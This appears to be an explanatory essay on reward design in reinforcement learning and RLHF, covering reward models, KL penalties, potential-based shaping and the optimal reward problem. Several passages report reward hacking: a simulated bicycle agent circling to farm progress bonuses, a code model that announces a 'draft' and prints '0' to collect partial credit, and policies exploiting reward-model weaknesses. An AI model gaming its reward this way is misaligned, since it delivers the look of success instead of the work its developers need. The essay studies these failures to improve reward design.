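# Reward Signals as Preference Estimates and as Incentives for an Optimizer

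## What are the two jobs of a reward signal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that can come from a game's scoreboard, a program that checks answers, or a second model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use such rewards to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions usefully.

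A reward signal has two jobs. The first is to measure how good an output is, by the standards of the designer or of the people whose preferences went into the score. The second is to steer the system, because the training algorithm changes it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually expect one number to do both jobs, but it is not obvious that one number can. Similarly, an exam may be quite a good measure of what pupils know until their teachers start teaching to it.

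### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert introduces the field with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, and the *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and it starts out random. The thermostat receives a reward after each action, and over many rounds the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that lead to more reward.

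Some invented numbers make the remaining terms exact. Let the reward at each step be minus the room's distance from 70°F. Let the heater warm the room by five degrees a step, and let the room hold its temperature when the heater is off. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the room at 60°F, the immediate reward is −10 whether heating starts now or one step later. With γ = 0.9, heating at once gives a return of −10 − 4.5 = −14.5, after which the room stays at 70°F and the reward is 0. Waiting one step before heating gives a return of −10 − 9 − 4.05 = −23.05.

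The *value* of a state is the return that a policy can expect from it, so 60°F has a value of −14.5 for a thermostat that acts well. (Lambert notes that papers in the field do not always distinguish this sense of "value" from moral values.) The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it does than the best action in the same state or, in the more common definition, than the policy's average action there. Measured against the best action, waiting has an advantage of −8.55. Two actions with identical rewards can therefore differ greatly in advantage, and someone who calls one of them "better" might mean its reward or its advantage.

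### From comparisons to a score

For a language model, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response. The episode ends there, so developers normally drop the discounting. But they lack a reward. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. No formula settles which poem is better, although most readers will have a preference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people also find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

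The procedure built on this fact, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the model behind the original recipe, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and for mathematics and code they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

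A comparison is not yet a number. To get from one to the other, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden strength and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The formula uses only score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, and comparisons alone cannot determine the scores' zero point.

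Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well, but it is less clear why it should work. Sun, Shen and Ton observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that it was originally a tool for matching players in games. A chess player meets many opponents, whereas people compare only a small fraction of the possible responses to any prompt, so the reward model has to score most responses by generalizing rather than from a record of wins and losses.

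In the last stage the policy π does not maximize the score alone. The usual objective, for prompts x and responses y, is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the *KL penalty*, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by β, a coefficient the designer picks. The divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is a reference model, typically the policy before this stage. A response that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference model does has a penalty of about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to raise the score.

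Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift away from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model rather than improve. The standard recipe therefore already includes a safeguard against errors in the score. A designer who fully trusted the score as a target would have less reason to keep the policy close to the reference model.

A score can also be optimized without changing the language model. In *best-of-n sampling*, as Lambert defines it, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. With four responses scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Only the order of the scores matters, not the gaps between them. The word *optimizer* can cover anything that changes or selects outputs to raise the score, whether a training algorithm, a search over samples or an agent that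 plans.

### Evaluating behavior and guiding it

On the *estimate view*, a reward should represent the designer's objective, or people's preferences, as accurately as possible. In a similar spirit, Liu and colleagues' survey treats reward modeling as a statistical problem in which the analyst uses human choices as noisy evidence to recover an unobserved function that measures the quality of each response. This view is attractive in practice because a developer can test an estimate on held-out comparisons before using it to train any policy, and can hope to reuse it for the next policy.

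The *incentive view* judges a reward by the behavior of the system trained on it. On this view, a distorted score is a better reward than an accurate one if it produces a better assistant. The usual terminology partly reflects this view. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) prefer the name "reward model" because it fits the use of these models as "an optimization target" rather than an accurate representation of human values.

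In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish the designer's objective reward function, which evaluates an agent's behavior, from the reward function built into the agent to guide that behavior, which the designer is free to choose. They write that the conventional approach "confounds these two roles" by using the objective reward for both. Separating the roles raises the optimal reward problem, which is to find the guiding reward that best serves the designer. If that reward differs from the objective one, the designer is, in their word, "misleading" the agent about the real objective to help it overcome its limitations.

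Bratman and colleagues assume that the designer knows the objective reward from the start, and they set aside the separate problem of learning it from people's answers or behavior. That assumption fails in RLHF, because nobody has the objective for a language model in a usable form. The reward model is both the developer's best guess at the objective and the signal the policy trains on. A bad result can therefore come from a wrong guess or from a right guess that guides training poorly, and the developer can't tell which from the result alone.

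### Four failing programs

Computer code is a clearer example, because a test suite can show, at least approximately, whether a program works. Suppose a model writes four programs for a hard problem with ten tests. The designer wants a program that passes all ten, but none of the four does, so an accurate score for whether each program works is 0.

Many current training methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), estimate an output's advantage by comparing its score with its group's average. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does not affect the signs.) The four programs' scores of zero are all correct, but their average is also zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

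Now let the designer give credit for the fraction of tests passed. The average becomes 0.4.

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, strict score | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, too slow on large inputs | 8 of 10 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Shortcut that works on typical inputs | 5 of 10 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Right method with one indexing mistake | 3 of 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Crashes at once | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.4 |

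The learner's update makes crashing less likely, which is surely progress. But it raises the probability of the brute-force program most, although no small repair will make that program fast enough, and it lowers the probability of the program that is one correction away from success.

Developers meet both halves of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) studies agents that write code to build and run machine learning models. The natural score stays at zero unless every step works, from loading the data to producing predictions, so the paper uses a scale that starts at −10 for complete failure and adds 0.1 for each step the program completes. *Agnostics* (2025) describes how partial credit can backfire. A model learning to program in Lua received 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without error but gave a wrong answer. It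 ended up worse at solving problems than a comparison model. During training, it often announced a "draft" and produced a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0".

Credit for each test passed is harder to earn without useful work. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the strict score under matched conditions. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the two runs finished about even, solving 40.9% and 40.6% of test problems at the first attempt. With sixteen attempts per problem, the models trained on partial credit solved about two percentage points fewer problems in all four pairings of model and algorithm. These gaps are small enough that they are better described as showing no benefit than as showing harm.

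The same researchers examined 392 problems for which no program in the sampled group passed every test. They had another language model sort the failures into those close to a correct solution and those on the wrong track. In 225 of the groups, partial credit made at least one wrong-track program more likely and at least one nearly correct program less likely. In one case, which closely resembles the top row of the table, a brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time and outscored a flawed program that was more useful to learn from.

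Part of the trouble is that many test suites consist mostly of easy tests. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs already passed it, and found that for 53% of the problems in one large collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy. A program can therefore beat its group's average by passing easy tests, while progress on the hard ones barely raises its score. The paper's method gives less weight to tests that have many others of similar difficulty, gives more weight to tests that programs rarely pass, and adds a separate reward for passing every test. It beat the strict score, and its largest gain over a competing method was 8.83 percentage points at the first attempt. Li and colleagues had also tried weighting tests by difficulty, without success. This may be because they fixed their weights in advance, while Wang and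 colleagues recompute theirs as the policy improves and still include the strict score in the reward.

A defender of the estimate view can argue that the fraction of tests passed, though an accurate count, is a poor estimate of how close a program is to working, which is arguably what the designer should have tried to estimate. A defender of the incentive view can answer that "closeness" only means something relative to what this learner can do next, so the designer is already choosing the score for its effect on training. Both would drop the plain count, but they would give different advice to someone building a reward model from human comparisons. When does a more accurate estimate of what people want also produce better behavior in the system that trains on it, and when does a designer have to choose between accuracy and better behavior?

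## Which changes to a reward leave the best behavior unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. A learner that gets a reward only on arrival may wander for a very long time before learning anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point, a result quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). On every lap, it collected the bonus for the part of the circle that led toward the goal.

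Suppose a goal five steps away on a straight road is worth 10, with no discounting, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step closer and 0 for each step away. Riding straight to the goal earns 5 + 10 = 15. Riding back and forth for 100 steps, 50 of them toward the goal, earns 50. A better learning algorithm would not help, because an agent that rides back and forth has correctly learned which behavior earns more reward.

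### The theorem and its proof

The obvious repair is to charge as much for a step away as the designer pays for a step closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds

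F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Every policy that is optimal with the addition is then also optimal without it, and the reverse. The potential doesn't have to be sensible for this to hold. (According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

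Every potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term vanishes if the final state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the task never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The learner's choices can't affect it, so it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

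This shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the differences in return between policies as well as which one is best. A policy that falls 3 points short of the best one without shaping also falls 3 points short with it, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes. Advantages don't change either. The same argument covers training with a KL penalty, because the penalty depends only on the policy.

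In the bicycle example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. Each step closer still gives a reward of 1, but each step away now gives a reward of -1.

| Route | Goal reward alone | With +1 closer, 0 away | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Back and forth for 90 steps, then to the goal | 10 | 60 | 15 |

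The first and third routes tie in the last column because they also tie in the first column. Without discounting, the original reward gives no bonus for arriving early, and the potential does not add one.

Discounting makes the cancellation harder to spot. With γ = 0.9, the step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and the step back loses only 0.5, which looks like the old fault again. The step back comes later, so its loss is discounted to 0.45, and the first round trip is worth 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95. Each further round trip is worth 0.81 times the one before, so riding back and forth forever adds up to 0.95/0.19 = 5. The straight ride earns the same 5 from the bonus, plus 6.56 for the goal. The bonuses cancel only if the γ in the bonus is the learner's discount factor.

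### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a difference of potentials is safe, but any other change may make a suboptimal policy score highest "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any bonus that is not a difference of potentials, the converse guarantees that the bonus changes the optimum in some environment, but not necessarily in the designer's own. On a one-way road, for example, where the rider can only go on or stop, the faulty bicycle bonus does no harm because the rider cannot collect it twice for the same stretch.

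A designer who doesn't know the dynamics, meaning which states follow from which actions, therefore needs the potential-based form to guarantee that the best behavior stays the same. Someone who does know them can safely make other changes too. *Reward Shaping* notes that the original converse assumes "complete" dynamics, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar one in 2022 from weaker assumptions. Adding a constant bonus of 1 per step changes nothing in a discounted task that never ends, because every policy collects it equally, but in a task that ends on arrival it rewards the rider for arriving late.

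Partial credit for computer programs can also leave the best behavior unchanged, even though the fraction of tests passed is not the strict score plus a difference of potentials. A program that passes every test gets the highest possible score under both rewards, so the best behavior is the same if the model can write such a program. If it can't, the best behavior under partial credit is to write whichever failing program passes the most tests, which is how the brute-force program caused harm.

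### What shaping does change

If the best policy stays the same, it may seem puzzling that shaping helps at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a neat answer. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the return from taking that action there. After each step with reward r, the Q-learning algorithm moves its estimate by some fraction of the error

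r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.

If one learner receives the shaping reward and starts with all its estimates at zero, and a second receives no shaping but starts with its estimates in each state s at Φ(s), the same extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters both learners' errors. It comes from the reward in the first learner and from the initial estimates for s′ and s in the second. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical corrections at every step, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Learners that choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically in the two cases.

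A fixed potential is thus a first guess about which states are promising. It influences what the learner tries early on, but the learner can eventually correct for a bad guess through experience. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, which, as Klassen observes, would make learning easy. In the thermostat example from the previous section, heating and waiting both had an immediate reward of −10 at 60°F. The state's value is −14.5 at 60°F and −5 at 65°F. With these values as potentials, the shaped reward is −10 + 0.9 × (−5) + 14.5 = 0 for heating and −10 + 0.9 × (−14.5) + 14.5 = −8.55 for waiting, so a thermostat that looks only one step ahead can now choose correctly. These shaped rewards are the two actions' advantages, which means a learned advantage can itself serve as a shaped reward.

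Wiewiora points out that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions before it first finds a goal. If the estimates start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but the learner with low estimates might never get near it.

### Where the guarantee stops

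The theorem's proof requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. The theorem can fail if the designer overlooks even one kind of ending. Suppose a language model earns a reward of 1 for completing a proof, with no discounting, and the potential is an estimate of its chance of success. At some point the estimate is 0.7 and the true chance is 0.6. If every ending has a potential of zero, the return from that point is −0.7 for stopping and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average for continuing, so the model does better to continue, as it would without shaping. But if the designer resets the potential only when a proof succeeds or fails, and not when the model gives up, stopping gives a return of 0 and becomes the better choice.

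Designers who learn a potential from data usually want to keep improving it during training. Recent papers disagree on whether the standard guarantee, that shaping leaves the best behavior unchanged, still holds when the potential changes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Length Value Model* that it "no longer applies directly," and they recommend freezing the potential first. Müller and Kudenko write that the guarantee still holds.

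Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, had already worked out the condition. The bonus has to be γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the learner arrived in each state. If a learner enters a state when its potential is 3, and an update raises the potential to 5 before the learner leaves, the bonus on leaving must subtract 3. The sum then telescopes as before, to minus the potential of the first state at the start. Subtracting 5 instead would leave a net loss of 2 at that state, which may lead the learner to prefer routes that avoid it.

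Zhang and colleagues are right about the 1999 theorem, which assumes a fixed potential, and Müller and Kudenko are right about the extended theorem, as long as the potential values are used consistently. Their own method achieves this consistency differently, by recalculating all stored rewards whenever the potential changes.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result on a maze whose shortest solution takes 41 steps. In one condition, they drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. In another, they biased the random potentials to encourage movement away from the goal. The agents still learned the 41-step route, but took longer than agents without shaping. They also prove that Wiewiora's equivalence fails for changing potentials, because initial estimates cannot include later changes to the potential, which can keep influencing what the learner explores.

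The maze results depend on training for long enough. With less training, the random potentials would probably have produced a worse policy than no shaping. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns which policies are optimal and doesn't guarantee which policy a learner will have reached when its training budget runs out.

In a second experiment, two agents played a game in which the first could choose a safe payoff of 5 or a gamble. The gamble paid 10 if both agents then picked the same action and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate to get the 10 in fewer than a tenth of the runs. Shaping with random potentials happened to make them do so more often. With several learners, shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing alone, but here it changed which equilibrium the agents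 settled into.

### Shaping in current training

The theorem is of almost no use when a language model's whole response counts as a single action, as in the previous section. The episode ends after one step, so the only potential-based bonus is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Adding such a constant doesn't affect Bradley–Terry comparisons or GRPO's advantages. To use shaping, developers have to break the response into steps, such as individual tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time.

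A model by Zhang and colleagues predicts, after each token of a response, a number between −1 and 0 that approaches 0 as the end gets closer. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to use this prediction in reinforcement learning. The first is to penalize the policy for every token, which changes the objective, so that a short answer can beat a slightly better long one. The second is to use the prediction as a potential. Tokens that bring the end closer then get an immediate bonus, but if the prediction at the start was −0.6, every response to that prompt gets the same discounted total bonus of 0.6, whatever its length. A developer who wants shorter answers needs the first method, because the second could only help the policy learn what the original reward already favored. Zhang and colleagues haven't trained a policy with either.

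Proofs divide more naturally into steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trained language models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. Lean reports whether a proof is valid and, if not, where the first error occurs. Besides the reward for a complete proof, Kim and Yun score each *tactic*, a single command in the proof. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the error onward score −0.1.

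In their comparison, the model trained on the final result alone solved 55.7% of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark within 32 attempts, and adding the tactic scores raised this to 57.1%. With 64 attempts, the scores raised it from 57.9% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a second benchmark, they added about one percentage point with 32 attempts and nothing with 64. These differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated measurements.

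Kim and Yun justify their scores by analogy with reward shaping. The ideal potential would be the probability that the model can complete the proof from its current state, which rises with every sound tactic and drops to zero at the first error. They use this analogy as a guide to designing a reward and state that it carries no formal guarantee of optimality.

They are right to disclaim it, because fixed scores replace a probability that nobody has estimated, and because the algorithm credits each tactic with its own score instead of the sum of the scores that follow, which the telescoping proof needs. A learner credited only for the immediate step receives the gain in potential without the later terms that would cancel it. Still, when Kim and Yun tried summing the later scores, the MiniF2F results were worse (55.3% and 57.5%), so the version further from the theorem worked better in practice.

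One of the failed proofs shows how the approximation can go wrong. For an Olympiad problem, the model wrote out nine special cases of the hypothesis and then called an arithmetic procedure that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Only the procedure call received the larger penalty. The nine special cases counted as sound even though they brought the proof no closer to completion. A real estimate of the chance of success would hardly have risen over those steps.

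Other designers give up the guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions, as program code, for agents in small grid worlds. In one task the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. On an 8×8 grid, agents with only the final reward succeeded 2.3% of the time. With a reward function that the language model had revised using results from short training runs, they succeeded 97.6% of the time. On a 5×5 grid, agents with only the final reward succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the language model's first-draft functions lowered this to 85.3%, with large differences between runs.

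Wang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions are not guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged. The functions don't apply the discount correction, and they may contain extra terms such as penalties for standing still. A one-time bonus for picking up the key cannot make an agent go in circles to collect it repeatedly, but it can make a detour past the key earn more reward than a direct route that doesn't need the key. Bonuses collected at every step are worse because they can reward prolonging an episode more than finishing it. A distorted optimum does little harm to an agent that almost never reaches the goal, so the risk seems reasonable on the larger grid but not on the smaller one.

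Müller and Kudenko's method is the most interesting of these for the dispute between the estimate view and the incentive view because it uses a preference model as the potential. They show pairs of camera images from a simulated robot to a small vision-language model, ask which image is closer to the goal, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. Earlier work used such a score directly as the reward, so errors in the answers could lead the robot to learn the wrong task. When the score is used as a potential, those errors can slow learning but don't change the optimal behavior.

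The resulting rewards are harmless as incentives, but they misstate what each moment is worth. In a task such as opening a drawer, the designer wants only success, which is worth 1, and the potential stays below 0.9. The robot can therefore receive nearly 0.9 for getting close to success, while the step that completes the task may add little more than 0.1, because the robot then loses the potential it has built up.

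A defender of the estimate view can accept such rewards without giving up much, because they still rank whole policies correctly and only the step-by-step numbers are misleading. On the incentive view, a designer may distort those numbers to speed up learning, but only in one particular form, and only if the underlying reward is correct. Müller and Kudenko have a correct reward because their simulator can detect whether the robot has succeeded. In RLHF, the objective is the reward model's score, and if that score is mistaken, adding a potential to it would preserve the mistaken optimum. The theorem also does not help a designer whose learner will never reach the optimum, and who might therefore do better by changing it.

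## Can a designer get more of what they want by rewarding something else?

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behavior is best, but a learner may never learn that behavior. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, simulated an agent that often runs out of time first. It moves around a 6×6 grid with a supply of worms in one corner and a fish pond in another. The designer values each worm the agent eats at 0.04 and each fish at 1. Worms are easier to get, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To get a fish, it has to carry a worm to the pond without eating it, and it has to go back for another worm before it can get the next fish.

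Sorg varied the agent's lifetime between 1,000 and 50,000 steps and, for each lifetime, searched for the reward that made the agent do best by the designer's values. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit, and the best reward strongly rewarded worms and heavily penalized fish, the reverse of the designer's own ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored fish and penalized worms, which discouraged the agent from eating its bait.

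The reversed reward gained only a little over the designer's own values. The large gains came with longer lifetimes. Agents trained on the designer's values started fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had added the best-performing constant to those values. With longer lifetimes, they still finished about 450 points behind, the value of 450 fish.

### The optimal reward problem

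The search that Sorg carried out is an instance of the optimal reward problem. As a formula, the designer looks for

R* = argmax_{R ∈ C} E[U(h)], where h ~ ⟨A(R), M⟩.

C is the set of rewards the designer will consider, and A(R) is agent A guided by reward R. M is the environment, h is the history of everything the agent observes and does there, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history. To evaluate a candidate R, the designer lets the agent learn and act under it, scores each resulting history with U, and averages the scores over many runs. If C includes the designer's own reward, the best candidate can't do worse than that reward.

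Unlike an accurate estimate of the objective, R* depends on the agent and the environment as well as the objective. Sorg showed this by making the agent act at random more often while changing nothing else. A random action may consume the bait on the way to the pond, so the agent needed a longer life before the best reward switched from worms to fish. Two designers with the same preferences but different learners should therefore use different rewards.

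### Rewarding an agent for drinking

Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced the problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) as a question about evolution, with an animal's fitness in place of the designer's objective. In their Hungry–Thirsty simulation, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. The agent's fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry, and water adds nothing. But the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after ten steps on average.

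Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, using a Q-learning agent with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. This reward won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Being thirsty as well lowers its reward by another 0.04 per step, so drinking raises its reward immediately, even if it has never found food. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Under some other rewards, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but ate too rarely.

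Someone who read the table as an estimate of the objective would wrongly conclude that water matters for its own sake. They would also conclude that a fed agent ought to be thirsty, but the rewards that suggest this are probably an accident of the search, since the agent spends so little time in the bottom row that those two numbers hardly affect its fitness.

The simplest way to turn fitness into reward, giving a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Rewards that also depended only on hunger, but could be negative when the agent was hungry, did much better, although they express the same preference. Singh and colleagues suggest this is probably because the agent's estimates start near zero, so once familiar actions have led to negative rewards, untried ones look better and the agent explores. A designer can therefore gain from a reward that improves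 exploration, even if it expresses the same preference.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) describe a simulation that counters one possible defense of the estimate view, that the thirst penalty only reflects how useful water is and a potential could do the same without changing the best behavior. Food is hidden in boxes, and in one version the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The winning reward penalized a hungry agent 0.01 per step when it had just opened a box and 0.05 for most other steps. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and was eating at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. A potential-based shaping bonus acts like an initial guess, which 10,000 steps with empty boxes might erase before it became useful.

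### An agent that cannot look far enough ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, matched particular rewards to particular limitations of the agent. Their foraging task uses a 3×3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible and gives a reward of 1 for each.

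The agent learns how the grid works and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position it needs to look eight steps ahead to reach a worm. An agent that looks three steps ahead from there finds a reward of zero on every path and chooses at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a *recency bonus* of

1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for repeating an action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. It sends the agent to places it hasn't visited lately, and sooner or later a worm comes within its planning range.

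At each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights on the bonus and on eating. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward could help. At depths of 8 and above, the designer's own reward produced the best possible behavior. In between, the reward they found helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

In a second test, Sorg and colleagues removed the limit on planning and restricted what the agent could observe. The agent could see the worm only when standing on it, and it planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant. For comparison, they included an unbounded agent that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

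| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, designer's own reward | 0.00001 | about 2 |
| Limited, random actions | 0.006 | about 1,200 |
| Limited, best internal reward | 0.075 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.115 | about 23,100 |

With the designer's own reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain that the agent's model of the grid wrongly predicts food in places where it has eaten before. The next worm is never in the same place as the last, so an agent that waits there never finds it. The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to recency, so repeating an action after ten steps earned about six times as much as eating a worm. This reward is a very poor description of what the designer wants, but it effectively counteracts this agent's mistake.

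In a third test, the short route to the food ran through a dark room with two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, though its model predicted that it would come out on the other. The best reward penalized the agent for visiting places where its model made errors, so it took the longer route. This raised its return from 0.014 to 0.0895 per step, just short of the 0.0903 that the researchers used as the optimum.

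### What happens as the agent improves

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a designer gains nothing by giving an unbounded agent a different reward, because an agent given the designer's own reward will maximize it. This is close to true by definition, since their unbounded agents can follow any rule from histories to actions, including the best one. The conjecture also implies that the possible gain from a different reward shrinks as the available agents get better. If that is right, the estimate view is correct in the limit, provided the designer's reward really is the objective, and every argument for rewarding something else depends on some particular weakness of the learner.

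Not every improvement to an agent brings designers closer to that limit. The limited-observation agent had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but its model was wrong, and better planning left it stuck in a dead end. The benefit of a different reward also doesn't fall steadily as agents improve. In the planning-depth test, it was zero for the weakest agent, rose for agents in between, and was zero again for the strongest.

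Changing the reward can help compensate for a flaw in the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy in small steps toward higher reward. The usual versions leave a discount term out of their updates, which biases them and can lead to worse policies. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that some combination of reward and discount factor makes the biased algorithm produce the same updates as the correct one. They also prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged, so it cannot correct this bias.

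One method trains a policy on a mixture of the designer's main reward and the designer's hints, then adjusts the mixture according to how the policy scores on the main reward alone. The weight on bad hints can fall to zero, so the designer needs to be careful only about the main reward.

### Whether the search is worth its cost

Finding R* may require training thousands of agents, and a designer with that much computing power could use it for a better agent instead. This objection applies only to the second of two claims that Bratman and colleagues distinguish. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward makes the limited agent do better than the designer's own reward does, however much computation it takes to find. *Strong mitigation* means that, with a fixed computing budget, the designer does better by using part of it to search for a reward than by using all of it for planning.

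To test the stronger claim, Bratman and colleagues split the agent into two parts. An *actor* plans with whatever reward it receives, and a *critic* chooses that reward and learns from the designer's objective which choices work. They compared this nested agent with an ordinary one given the same computing time per decision. In a small foraging task, the nested agent did better when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary agent could plan far enough ahead on its own and did better.

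The approach also worked in the board game Othello, where the critic learned how much to reward the actor for holding each of the 64 squares. At the largest setting, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per decision as an ordinary agent with the same planning settings. But when both had equal time, the nested agent still did better with shallower planning and a learned reward than the ordinary agent did with deeper planning and a reward only for winning.

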